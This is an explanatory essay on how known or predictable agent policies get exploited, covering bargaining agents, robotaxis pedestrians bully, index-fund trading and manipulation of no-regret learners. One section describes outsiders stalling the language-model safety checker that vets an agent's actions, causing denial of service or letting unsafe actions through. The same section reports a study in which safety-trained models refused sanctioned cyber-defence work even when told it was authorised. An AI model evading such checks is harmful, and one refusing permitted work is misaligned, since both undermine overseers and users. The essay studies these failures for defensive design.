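Experiments on bargaining agents show how much a seller has to work out when it doesn't know a buyer's limit. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trains a seller to negotiate with several buyers at once. In one negotiation, over an item listed at $34.99, one buyer had a hidden budget of $38.37 and another had $25.83. The seller first chose the buyer with the larger budget, because its opening bid of $10.45 was the highest, and answered with the list price. If the seller had known the budgets, it could have tried to get $3.38 more than the list price from that buyer and avoided wasting time offering the list price to the other.

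In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a buyer and a seller each have a private limit, drawn at random. In a rice scenario, the seller's minimum lies between 1.20 and 2.10 and the buyer's maximum between 2.10 and 3.00. The average gap is 0.90, so an even split would leave the buyer with 0.45 on average. A seller who knew the buyer's maximum and could hold out for it would leave the buyer with almost nothing.

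*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, instructs a buying agent never to accept a price above its limit and never to reveal that limit in its messages. The client wants both in the share market too. But the instructions also tell the buyer to infer the seller's hidden characteristics from its prices and language, and a seller can try the same against the buyer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) uses a benchmark from economic theory in which rational parties agree within two rounds even though only the buyer knows the demand, partly because their offers and choices convey information.

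A buyer sometimes benefits when the seller can read its spending limit. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) gives buying agents one of five budgets, the lowest of which is 20% below the wholesale price. A seller who could read that lowest budget would know that no profitable deal was possible, and both sides could avoid up to 30 rounds of haggling. A low limit can also strengthen the buyer's position if the seller believes it.

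The amounts in these examples are upper estimates of a seller's possible gain, because they assume that the buyer gives way whenever its limit allows. The experiments on private limits test bargaining with the limit hidden. Measuring how much a buyer loses when its mandate is readable would require the same agents to bargain over the same goods with the limit hidden in one trial and visible in the other.

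### Refusals and halts that outsiders can trigger

Many safety rules require an agent to refuse a request or stop working in certain circumstances. A guarantee that the agent always halts when the safety check raises an alarm is attractive to a regulator, and Schneider's monitors can enforce guarantees of this kind. But because the halt is mandatory, anyone who can set off the alarm can stop the agent.

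This adversary doesn't need to know anything else about the agent's plans. He profits because somebody depends on the agent's work, for example when a shop's ordering agent stops during a sale and customers go to a competitor. Agents also read emails, web pages and documents written by outsiders, so an outsider may be able to influence the check.

*From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that outsiders with no access to an agent's internals can stall the language model that checks its actions for long enough to deny service, and that the delay can spread to other agents sharing the same checker. Some systems let actions through when the check runs out of time or computing power, so stalling the checker can also let unsafe actions through. If the designer makes the agent halt instead, the safety guarantee holds, but the outsider still succeeds in denying service.

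The paper recommends checks with a fixed limit on the resources they use. Fast filters with fixed rules come closer to this, but their speed only removes the delay. They will still halt the agent if an outsider can supply material that meets the condition for a halt.

Refusals can also obstruct legitimate work when nobody is trying to trigger them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined requests from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition and found that safety training led language models to refuse legitimate defenders. Telling the models that the work was authorised didn't reliably reduce the refusals and may have increased them. This is evidence that a model's permitted responses can be too narrow, but not that attackers trigger refusals on purpose. Because these refusals are learned tendencies, an adversary can't rely on them as he could on a verified rule.

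An outsider gains less from triggering a halt if the halt is narrow. FORGE, for instance, can block one suspicious email while the agent carries on with its other tasks. Triggering that rule stops the email, which may still matter, but doesn't shut down the whole service.

### What a zero-knowledge proof hides

A firm may want to prove that its agent keeps a rule without showing anyone the agent's program. Zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, can convince a verifier that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

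A common illustration uses a colour-blind verifier and two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. She holds one ball in each hand, puts both hands behind her back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls. When she shows them again, the prover tells her whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and his chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. She becomes convinced that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which is red, because each answer told her only whether she had swapped them, which she already knew.

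The firm that runs the selling agent could publish a fingerprint of its program and prove that the program never sells in slots 1 or 8. The rival would learn that rule and nothing else about the code or today's draw, but the rule is all he needs to earn his 1.67 a day. Similarly, a proof that the agent sells at once after a 5% fall would hide the rest of the policy but reveal the forced move.

The firm can reveal less by proving a less specific statement. Suppose the client privately approves a list of slots and the firm publishes only the list's fingerprint. The firm then proves that the agent keeps to the list with that fingerprint. The client knows the list, so she gets the full assurance, while the rival learns only that a list exists. But a regulator who hasn't seen the list learns no more than the rival, and has no assurance about the first and last slots.

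A payment network could use the same technique to check a price against a hidden cap. In AP2's current design, whoever checks the cap has to read it. With a zero-knowledge proof, a checker would learn that a price of $199 is within the cap, but not whether the cap is $200 or $500. Hiding the cap would not protect an agent that buys at the first price its cap allows, because a seller can start high and lower the price until the agent buys.

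## Evidence from streets and financial markets

When an agent's rule is widely known, people may react to it in ways that a worked example leaves out. Self-driving taxis and index funds have both followed well-known rules for years. The taxis stop for people in their path, and the funds buy and sell shares on dates that everyone in the market knows.

### A pedestrian against a car that always yields

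*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing a street to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, the pedestrian and the car each save time by going first, but a collision is far worse for both than waiting. The table shows these outcomes in seconds gained or lost. The numbers are illustrative and are not Millard-Ball's.

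| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian +10, car 0 | Both −1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | Both 0 | Pedestrian 0, car +10 |

The pedestrian should wait if she expects the car to keep going and cross if she expects it to yield, but she can't be sure what a human driver will do. Let q be the chance that the driver is drunk or distracted and doesn't stop. Crossing is worthwhile only if the expected gain, (1 − q) × 10, is greater than the expected loss, q × 1,000,000, so q must be below about 1 in 100,000. She should therefore wait even for a driver who stops 9,999 times out of 10,000. Millard-Ball observes that on most streets pedestrians give way even when they have the right of way.

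If a car always yields, the right-hand column of the table no longer applies. Crossing now saves the pedestrian 10 seconds and has no downside, so she should cross even to save one second. Millard-Ball added that the car must have enough room to brake. He predicted that pedestrians in dense city centres would cross at will and that self-driving cars would be slow there. He also expected such cars to cut in front of one another, because each could rely on the other to brake.

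Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed a similar game between a cyclist and a car, with payoffs they chose themselves. Compared with waiting, the cyclist gains 14 points by riding across if a human driver stops and loses 508 if the driver doesn't. Riding and waiting are therefore equally good for him when the driver keeps going about 2.7% of the time (14/522). At the game's equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the cyclist rides in front of human drivers only about 6% of the time. He always rides in front of a self-driving car, because stopping is the car's best choice whatever he does. In their simulations, collisions still became rarer as the share of self-driving cars rose.

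In a second version, the cyclist loses priority and is fined 15 points if he crosses in front of a car that stops, so he waits and the car goes. But Michieli and Badia assume the fine is certain, and Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* doubts that Western cities would enforce one. It points out that Virginia, California, Denver and New York City have all decriminalised jaywalking since 2020.

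Millard-Ball's prediction came from a model. UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, an article about his work, reports that he had not yet managed to step in front of a self-driving car himself. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out that the prediction requires pedestrians to know which cars drive themselves. In The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016), Millard-Ball said that asserting your right of way is worthwhile only once there are enough self-driving cars, and that some people would let them through anyway.

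People also may not calculate as the game assumes. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* connected a pedestrian simulator to a driving simulator to study 32 pairs of people at crossings. Their behaviour varied widely and did not follow the equilibrium of standard game theory. A model with more realistic assumptions about behaviour reduced the prediction error by about two-thirds.

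### How people treat robotaxis

The clearest evidence from real roads so far concerns how other drivers behave around self-driving cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they interacted with a self-driving car. The experimenters attributed this to people exploiting the car's defensive driving. Two other studies the paper cites, one using data from the robotaxi company Waymo, also found that drivers follow self-driving cars more closely.

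A driver may follow a car closely simply because it brakes smoothly and the driver trusts it. Accepting a smaller gap in traffic is better evidence of exploitation, at least where the driver relies on the other car to slow down. In a driving simulator study, *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026), people accelerated differently depending on whether a self-driving car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. This is consistent with drivers adapting to a car's rule, but it doesn't show that they took advantage of it.

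The evidence on pedestrians is mixed. In a 2025 survey, *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving*, pedestrians said they would be more cautious in front of automated vehicles than ordinary ones in all but one scenario. This contradicts the prediction, but the answers are self-reported, and many respondents may never have encountered a robotaxi.

*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) also seems to contradict it. Pedestrians gave way in 46% of near-collisions with self-driving cars and 37% of those with human drivers. However, these events came from a trained simulation of both the cars and the pedestrians, and the mix of speeds differed between the two groups. When the car was fast and the pedestrian slow, pedestrians gave way slightly less often to self-driving cars (73.6%) than to human drivers (77.5%).

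Individual reports describe the behaviour that Millard-Ball predicted. A driver in Austin told her TikTok followers that she goes ahead of Waymo's cars at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, according to InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*. Robotaxi users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that the cars kept letting others go first and that other vehicles cut them off. One user remembered a car standing still for more than half an hour.

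Some people stop robotaxis to get at the passengers. In *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024), four passengers told the Washington Post that people had followed or obstructed their robotaxis or tried to get in. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo car for six minutes and shouted at the three people inside for giving money to a robot. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that the passengers called Waymo and learned that they could not override the car and that the company would not drive it away remotely. The car left once the man stepped far enough back. The AI Incident Database lists a similar case from May 2026, in which vandals smashed a robotaxi with a rider trapped inside.

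These incidents meet the three conditions for serious exploitation. The car has only one permitted action when a person stands in front of it, anyone can create that situation, and doing so takes almost no effort. The reports don't show how often this happens, though. Waymo provided 15 million trips in 2025, according to The New York Times' *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), so even several hundred such attacks would affect a tiny share of them. Small delays at stop signs and crossings, which don't make the news, may well add up to more lost time than the attacks do.

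### Whether assertive driving removes the forced move

Waymo has responded by changing how its cars drive. Chris Ludwick, one of its product managers, told the Wall Street Journal that the company wanted the cars to be "confidently assertive", because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes one car that set off alongside its neighbour at a four-way stop instead of waiting its turn, and another that began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian had walked past its front. The cars will now also cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. Waymo says its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers.

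All these changes concern situations in which the car has more than one safe action. Suppose a car travels at 8 metres per second, about 29 kilometres per hour, and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. It needs 8²/(2 × 4) = 8 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is at the kerb 30 metres ahead, the car can safely slow down or keep going, and she doesn't know which it will do. An assertive car will keep going more often, so she can no longer count on it to wait.

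If a pedestrian steps into the road and stays there, even an assertive car has to stop before it reaches her. It can delay braking for the first 22 metres, but she knows it will stop. If she steps out less than 8 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time, and only that physical limit deters her. Assertiveness therefore works against people who wait to see what the car will do, but not against those willing to move first. SFist reports that people still exploit the software's instruction to stay stopped when someone is too close.

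Other vehicles can force the same move. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes a Waymo car that tried to overtake police vehicles slowing traffic on a California freeway. An officer steered into its path and the car fell back. The officer had the authority to do this, but a driver without it could make the same manoeuvre.

A car could deter people who move first if it sometimes refused to yield. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a controller based on this idea. The car and the pedestrian repeatedly choose to go fast or slow as they approach the same point, and the car draws each choice at random. Its chance of slowing rises as they get closer, but some chance of not yielding always remains. If the threat is a real collision, the controller breaks the rule that makes the car acceptable. Soni and Fox suggest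 the milder threat of passing uncomfortably close without touching anyone.

In their experiment, 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a real driverless vehicle. The pedestrians became more likely to yield as they got closer, in a pattern that fitted the model well. They won 57% of the 572 recorded moments of conflict. The experimenter started the car closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, so that figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street. For safety, the car moved at only 0.2 metres per second and the pedestrians had to take small steps. No trial used a car that always yields, so the experiment doesn't show how much time the threat saves.

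The model fitted best when an encounter in the collision zone was as bad for the pedestrian as losing 3 seconds. With a penalty this small, a pedestrian who saves 10 seconds by crossing first should cross unless the car carries out its threat in more than 10/13, or about 77%, of encounters. A fast car passing close by would probably frighten people more, but someone who has come to attack a robotaxi is unlikely to mind it coming close.

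Although the car was unpredictable, pedestrians could rely on the safety operator on board to stop it. The operator could cut the power at any time and had to do so three times. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would not have been so aggressive without this protection.

### Why index funds trade on known dates

An index fund promises to match the return of an index, which is a published list of shares with a weight for each. The company behind the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American firms, usually announces several days ahead that it will add a share. It calculates the index's return as if an investor bought the new share at the last closing price before the change takes effect. A fund matches the index exactly if it buys at that moment, but risks a different return if it buys earlier or later.

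Suppose a share costs $100 when an index provider announces that it will join an index. Other traders buy it because they know that index funds will have to, and it closes at $105 on the day the funds buy. A month later it is back at $102. Each fund has paid $3 too much, but the index also added the share at $105, so an investor who checks only whether a fund matched its index can't see the loss.

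Antti Petajisto (2011), in *The Index Premium and Its Hidden Cost for Index Funds*, found that between 1990 and 2005, shares rose by an average of 8.8% when they joined the S&P 500 and fell by 15.1% when they left it. For the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, they rose by 4.7% and fell by 4.6%. He estimated that this costs index fund investors at least 0.21% to 0.28% of their holdings per year for the S&P 500, and 0.38% to 0.77% for the Russell 2000. On $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund, that is $21 to $28 a year, which is more than the cheapest such funds charge in fees.

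Not all of this cost comes from being predictable. Funds that buy a large part of a company's shares would push up the price even if nobody expected the purchase. A better test compares funds that announce their trades with funds that don't. *Should Passive Investors Actively Manage Their Trades?* (Sida Li, 2021) makes this comparison for exchange-traded funds. Li estimates that transparent rebalancing cost about 0.67% of the value traded, roughly three times as much as similar trades by other institutions, and that funds that concealed their rebalancing paid less. At that rate, a fund that replaces a tenth of its portfolio in a year would lose about 0.067% of its total value. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because funds that choose secrecy may differ in other ways.

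In *The Disappearing Index Effect* (2022), Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that the average price rise for a share joining the S&P 500 fell from more than 7% in the 1990s to less than 1% in the 2010s, although funds tracking the index had grown enormously. This is partly because many new members now come from an index of medium-sized companies, so funds tracking that index sell the share just as S&P 500 funds buy it. Traders have also become better at anticipating the changes and supplying the shares. The smaller jump may still understate the cost, since a trader who correctly predicts an addition can buy before the announcement.

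### When an announcement attracts buyers

Advance notice can even make trading cheaper. In *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium* (1991), Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer modelled sunshine trading, in which someone announces a large order before placing it, and identified two reasons why this can help.

Announcing a sale in advance can get the seller a better price for two reasons. The first is that buyers worry about why somebody is selling. Suppose there is one chance in four that the seller knows bad news that makes a $100 share worth only $80. A careful buyer will then offer no more than $95. If everybody knows that the seller has to sell for reasons unrelated to the company, the buyer can drop the $5 discount. An index fund's claim that it has to sell is especially believable because anyone can check that its rule requires the trade. The second reason is that an announcement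 gives people who might want the shares time to raise money and take part.

In the model, announcing an order usually lowers costs for the trader who does it, but it may raise them for others. Once traders without inside knowledge have announced their orders, a larger share of the remaining orders comes from people who have it, so buyers treat those orders with more suspicion.

The United States Oil Fund provided a real test. It holds oil futures, which are contracts to buy oil in a particular month at a price fixed now. To avoid taking delivery of the oil, each month the fund sells the contracts that will soon expire and buys later ones, on dates it publishes in advance. These trades are large enough to be an obvious target for other traders. In *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades*, Hendrik Bessembinder, Allen Carrion and colleagues (2016) found that trading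 conditions on those dates were better than usual. The gap between buying and selling prices was narrower, there were more standing orders to trade against, and more traders were supplying them.

This is good evidence that known trading dates can attract willing counterparties. But the study compares the fund's trading days with other days, not with how the fund would have done if it had traded in secret. It might have done even better by concealing its dates.

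### When an announcement attracts predators

*Predatory Trading*, by Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen (2005), models the opposite outcome, in which other traders sell alongside someone who is forced to sell, then buy back. A simplified version shows how these other traders profit. Suppose a share costs $100 and its price falls by $1 for each block that outside investors have to absorb. A trader in financial trouble must sell ten blocks. If she sells alone, the price drops from $100 to $90 and she gets $95 a share on average.

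Suppose a predator also owns ten blocks and sells them at the same pace. The price drops to $80, and each trader gets an average of $90 per block. When the forced sale is over, the predator buys his ten blocks back as the price climbs from $80 to $90, paying an average of $85. He makes $5 per block, the same amount per block that his selling cost the distressed trader.

His profit depends on her having to sell. If she could wait, he would sell his ten blocks as the price fell from $100 to $90, then buy them back as it rose. He would sell and buy at the same average price, $95, and lose money after fees. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also show that a trader can profit by causing another trader's crisis, as the rival does when he triggers the selling agent's 5% rule.

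Competition between predators reduces the damage. When several traders have sold, each wants to buy back before the others drive the price up. They start buying before the forced sale ends, which supports the price for the distressed trader.

How quickly the price recovers also matters. In the example above, each sale lowers the price until somebody buys the shares back. If prices instead recover soon after each sale, a predator gains little by selling early, because the price is back to normal by the time the forced sale begins. He makes more by buying from the forced seller at a small discount and selling later. Bessembinder and colleagues extended the theory to such markets and found that even a single trader with advance knowledge may help the seller, which fits their evidence from the busy oil futures market.

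Torsten Schöneborn and Alexander Schied (2009) combined these factors in *Liquidation in the Face of Adversity*. In their model, whether the other traders buy from the seller or sell alongside her depends on how prices respond to trades, how many of them know about the sale, and how much longer they can hold their positions than she can. The same conditions determine whether she should announce her plans or keep them secret.

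The selling agent is in nearly the worst position because it must sell the whole block by the end of the day, the sale moves the price, and only one rival knows which slot it will sell in. If fifty traders knew, some would probably compete to buy the block. A leak to a single rival can therefore do more harm than a public announcement.

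## Which guarantees are safe to make public

Publishing a policy does not harm an agent if the policy already accounts for an opponent who knows it. Publishing can even help the agent if others respond helpfully, as when announcing a large sale attracts buyers.

### A mix the opponent may know

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin at the same moment. The first player wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses.

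Suppose she shows heads with probability p, and he knows p. If he shows heads, she wins p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 per round on average. If he shows tails, she wins 1 − 2p. In an example from Duke University lecture slides, a player favours one side 60% of the time, her opponent always picks the reply that beats that side, and she loses 0.2 per round on average. Only p = 1/2 makes both averages 0. She can safely tell him that p = 1/2, because no reply lowers her average. But if he learns how her coin will land, he wins every round.

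John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, the highest average payoff one player can guarantee herself equals the lowest average payoff her opponent can hold her to. This number is the value of the game. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, considers it a reasonable forecast of what sophisticated players will average over many rounds, because a player who gets less can switch to a random mix of actions that guarantees the value. She can safely publish that mix because the guarantee holds even against her opponent's best reply.

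The value can be a loss for the client. If the rival loses nothing by guessing wrong, choosing among all eight slots with equal probability limits him to 10 a day, and no other set of probabilities does better. The client can therefore safely publish those probabilities, although publishing the ban on the first and last slots helped the rival.

Preparing for the worst reply can be too cautious when the opponent has interests of his own. In another game from the Duke slides, the first player gets 0 from Up if the second player chooses Left and 3 if he chooses Right. Down gives her 1 if he chooses Left and 2 if he chooses Right. If he wanted to hurt her, he would choose Left, so she would choose Down to guarantee herself at least 1. But he earns 1 from Right and nothing from Left, whatever she does, so he will choose Right, and she should choose Up and get 3.

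### Gaining from a commitment

A commitment is a policy that an agent announces in advance and that others believe it will follow. In game theory, the leader commits to a policy and the follower responds to it. The table shows the leader's payoff first. Conitzer uses the same game with the leader's payoffs lower by 1.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
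| Leader plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays Up, which earns her 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. He expects this and plays Left, so she gets 2. If she can commit to Down, he plays Right and she gets 3.

She can do better still by committing to a mix. If she plays Up with probability p, he averages p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so he is willing to play Right as long as p is at most 1/2. She then averages 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p. An even mix gives her 3.5 if he breaks the tie in her favour. If she doesn't want to rely on that, she can play Up 49% of the time and average 3.49. Either mix lowers the follower's average from 1 to about 0.5.

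She averages 3.5 only if he can't see the draw. If he sees it each time, he plays Left after Up and Right after Down, and she averages (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. In that case she should commit to Down, which gives her 3.

Her announcement alone wouldn't convince him, because if he believed it and played Right, she would gain 1 by playing Up whenever she drew Down. He can foresee this, so he plays Left. They could make her promise credible by drawing her action with the coin-tossing procedure described earlier. This requires that she reveal her secret choice only after he has moved, and that she face a penalty of more than 1 for ignoring the result.

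*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves that in two-player games, the right to commit to a mix of actions never hurts a leader who chooses the mix well. She can always commit to the mix she would have played in equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium reply is then as good for him as before. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) gives a short proof. Finding the leader's best commitment is the same problem as finding her best correlated equilibrium, except that she doesn't have to want to obey, and dropping that requirement can't lower her best result.

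To choose well, the leader needs to know what the follower wants. Suppose he actually gets 1.2, not 1, when she plays Up and he plays Left. If she commits to an even mix, he averages 0.6 from Left and 0.5 from Right, so he plays Left and she averages 1.5, less than she got without committing. A leader who is unsure of his payoffs can leave a margin for error. If she plays Up only 40% of the time, he still prefers Right, and she averages 3.4.

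A leader with several followers may gain by telling one of them the result of a random draw and hiding it from another. Conitzer and Korzhyk describe a wildlife manager who wants a lion to come out to one of two open places. The lion avoids people and has a safe hiding place. A photographer will leave home only if his chance of finding the lion is better than even. The manager tosses a coin to decide which place to visit and signals the lion to go to the other. The lion can safely go there, and the photographer, who knows only that the coin is fair, has no reason to leave home. If he also learned the result, he would go to the lion's place, and the lion would hide.

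Security services already use optimal commitments. Conitzer and Korzhyk cite the placement of checkpoints and dog teams at Los Angeles International Airport. Like the guard schedules discussed earlier, this placement relies on attackers not knowing the day's positions, though they may know the probabilities.

### A spending limit that lowers the price

A seller who can see a buyer's spending limit may raise the price to meet it, but a low enough limit can push the price down. Suppose a good is worth 120 to the buyer and costs the seller 60. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, so either side could give way. If the buyer can prove that it cannot pay more than 70, the seller can accept 70 and gain 10, or refuse and gain nothing. If the seller accepts, the buyer gains 50, compared with 30 if they had split the difference at 90.

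Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained this tactic with the example of a house worth $20,000 to its buyer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller knows he won't pay it. In Schelling's second example, which resembles a shopping agent's mandate, a company's board authorises an agent to pay $16,000 and "not a cent more", and cannot meet again for months.

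The $200 cap in the earlier shopping example hurt the buyer because it was above the price that competitors charged. A limit of 110 would also hurt the buyer here, since a seller who would have settled for 90 would have a reason to hold out for 110. A buyer should therefore publish a limit only if that limit is below the price the buyer would otherwise expect to pay.

The tactic can still fail. If the seller cannot see the limit or doesn't believe in it, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The seller may also commit first, say to 110, and leave the buyer to take that price or go without. If both commit at the same time to incompatible prices, there is no sale. Schelling gives the example of two parties bargaining by letter who each sign a final offer before the other's arrives.

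A commitment is also weak if somebody can cancel it. In the example of the house, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Similarly, if a shopping agent's client can raise its cap from her phone in a few seconds, a seller has good reason to refuse 70 and wait. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* models offers that may or may not turn out to bind the player who makes them. As both sides' power to commit shrinks to zero, the results approach those of a standard formula for dividing the gains from a deal.

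A low limit is also risky when the buyer doesn't know the seller's cost. If the cost is equally likely to be 60 or 80, a limit of 70 gains the buyer 50 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 25. A limit of 80 gains it 40 every time. A shop that sells to thousands of agents may also refuse a deal it would accept from a single customer, because giving way once would weaken its position with all the others. Schelling observes that the advantage goes to the party who can point to many other negotiations.

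### What learning agents promise

Many agents that set prices or place bids learn from experience, and their designers can prove bounds on their regret. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned in total by playing the best single action in every round, assuming the opponent's moves stayed the same. A learning algorithm is "no-regret" if its expected regret per round falls towards zero over time, whatever the opponent does.

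An agent can't guarantee that it will do nearly as well as the best fixed action if an opponent can calculate its next action. Hartline (2026) proves this in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. If the agent uses no randomness, an opponent who sets the payoffs can give 0 to the action it is about to choose and 1 to every other. The agent then scores 0 over n rounds, although at least one fixed action would have scored n/2 or more. Exponential weights, a standard randomised algorithm, avoids this problem by choosing actions with higher past payoffs more often. With payoffs between 0 and 1, its average regret, or shortfall per round against the best fixed action, is at most 2√(ln k / n) after n rounds, where k is the number of actions. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, that limit is about 0.02.

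Swap regret is a stricter measure of how much the agent would have gained by replacing each action with another wherever it occurred, for example by selling in slot 5 every time it sold in slot 3. A "no-swap-regret" algorithm ensures that the most any set of such replacements would have gained per round shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows. This guarantee includes the ordinary one, because replacing every action with the same one amounts to playing a fixed action.

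The third term, "mean-based," describes how an algorithm behaves, not what it guarantees. A mean-based learner almost always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far, and the probability that it plays an action that lags far enough behind is close to zero. Exponential weights and several other popular no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

### What an opponent can earn from a learner

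*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares an opponent's earnings with the Stackelberg value, V, the most he could earn per round by committing to a mix. V is 3.5 in the leader's game above.

Under mild conditions, an opponent can provably average nearly V against a no-regret learner. He plays his best commitment in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best reply, which it must find to keep its regret low. In the leader's game, a leader who plays Up 49% of the time will average nearly 3.49 against any no-regret follower, without announcing or proving anything. The follower averages about 0.51, roughly half of what it would get in the ordinary equilibrium. An opponent who is told that an agent has no regret therefore learns that he can act as leader.

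Deng and colleagues also show that if the learner has no swap regret, the opponent can't average more than V, apart from an amount that vanishes over time. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played action b, the opponent's moves average out to some mix. If b were clearly worse than the best reply to that mix, the learner would have gained by replacing b in all those rounds, which means it would have swap regret. So b must be close to a best reply, and the opponent can't have averaged much more than V in those rounds. The same is true for every other action.

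Ordinary no-regret is enough to guarantee this ceiling in two cases. In a zero-sum game, V equals the value of the game, and the learner's guarantee prevents the opponent from getting more than that. If the learner has only two actions, no-regret implies no-swap-regret, because the gain from swapping the two actions is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other.

### A learner with no regret that an opponent can steer

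With three actions, an opponent can earn more than V from a mean-based learner. The table adapts a game from Deng and colleagues, who use a vanishingly small number instead of 0.1. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

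The opponent wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if he commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, which gives him −2. If he plays Bottom half the time or less, no reply gives him more than 0 on average, so V is 0.

Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action that would have given it the highest total so far. The opponent plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the rest.

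| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

During the first 500 rounds, Mid falls so far behind that it can't catch up until the very end. The learner therefore plays Right for the last 450 rounds, and the opponent earns 2 in each. His total is 900, or 0.9 per round. Real no-regret algorithms shift more gradually between actions with similar totals, but Deng and colleagues prove that the trick still works against them.

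The learner gained 50 from Left, lost 50 when the opponent switched, and earned nothing from Right. No fixed action would have earned more than this total of 0, so its regret is zero. Its swap regret is 450, because Mid would have earned 1 in every round where the learner played Right. Even so, the learner did no worse than the 0 it would have earned if the opponent had committed openly.

As Hartline explains, a no-swap-regret learner escapes because it keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it played each action. When it switches to Right, the record for Right starts fresh and soon shows that Mid would have given a higher payoff. The learner then moves to Mid, and the opponent starts losing 2 per round.

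The same weakness appears in trade. Hartline describes a result by Braverman and colleagues (2018) in which a seller repeatedly sells to a buyer that uses a mean-based algorithm. The seller can take the buyer's whole gain from trade by manipulating the algorithm, without reading a spending limit.

### Where no swap regret is not enough

The ceiling may take effect slowly. In one of Hartline's examples, the leader earns 1 if she plays Up and the follower plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The follower earns a tiny amount ε if she plays Up and he plays Right, and 0 otherwise. He prefers Right whenever she might play Up, so V is 0. But he loses little by playing Left. If ε is 0.01, a follower with a swap regret of 0.005 per round could play Left throughout while she plays Up half the time, which would earn her 0.5 per round. A regret bound is therefore reassuring only if it is small compared with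 what the learner could gain from a better choice.

The ceiling also applies to a single learner. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider an online marketplace where several sellers use pricing algorithms and the marketplace's owner tries to profit from them. With one learner, the no-regret algorithms that an opponent can't manipulate are exactly those with no swap regret, where "can't manipulate" means that the opponent does at least as well by sticking to one mix of actions as by changing his play over time. With several independent learners, the owner may still be able to manipulate them jointly even if each has no swap regret. Their actions can become correlated over time without any communication, for instance if two sellers both switch between the same two prices every other round.

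Collina and colleagues design algorithms that protect the whole group, but the algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and there is no known efficient way to do this in general. They prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. Sellers who shared a secret source of randomness could act as one learner and avoid the problem, but regulators tightly restrict what competitors may share.

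An opponent's minimum earnings change too. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an opponent facing two no-regret learners earns less than V. He can still secure a different value, defined by assuming that the learners reply with a correlated equilibrium.

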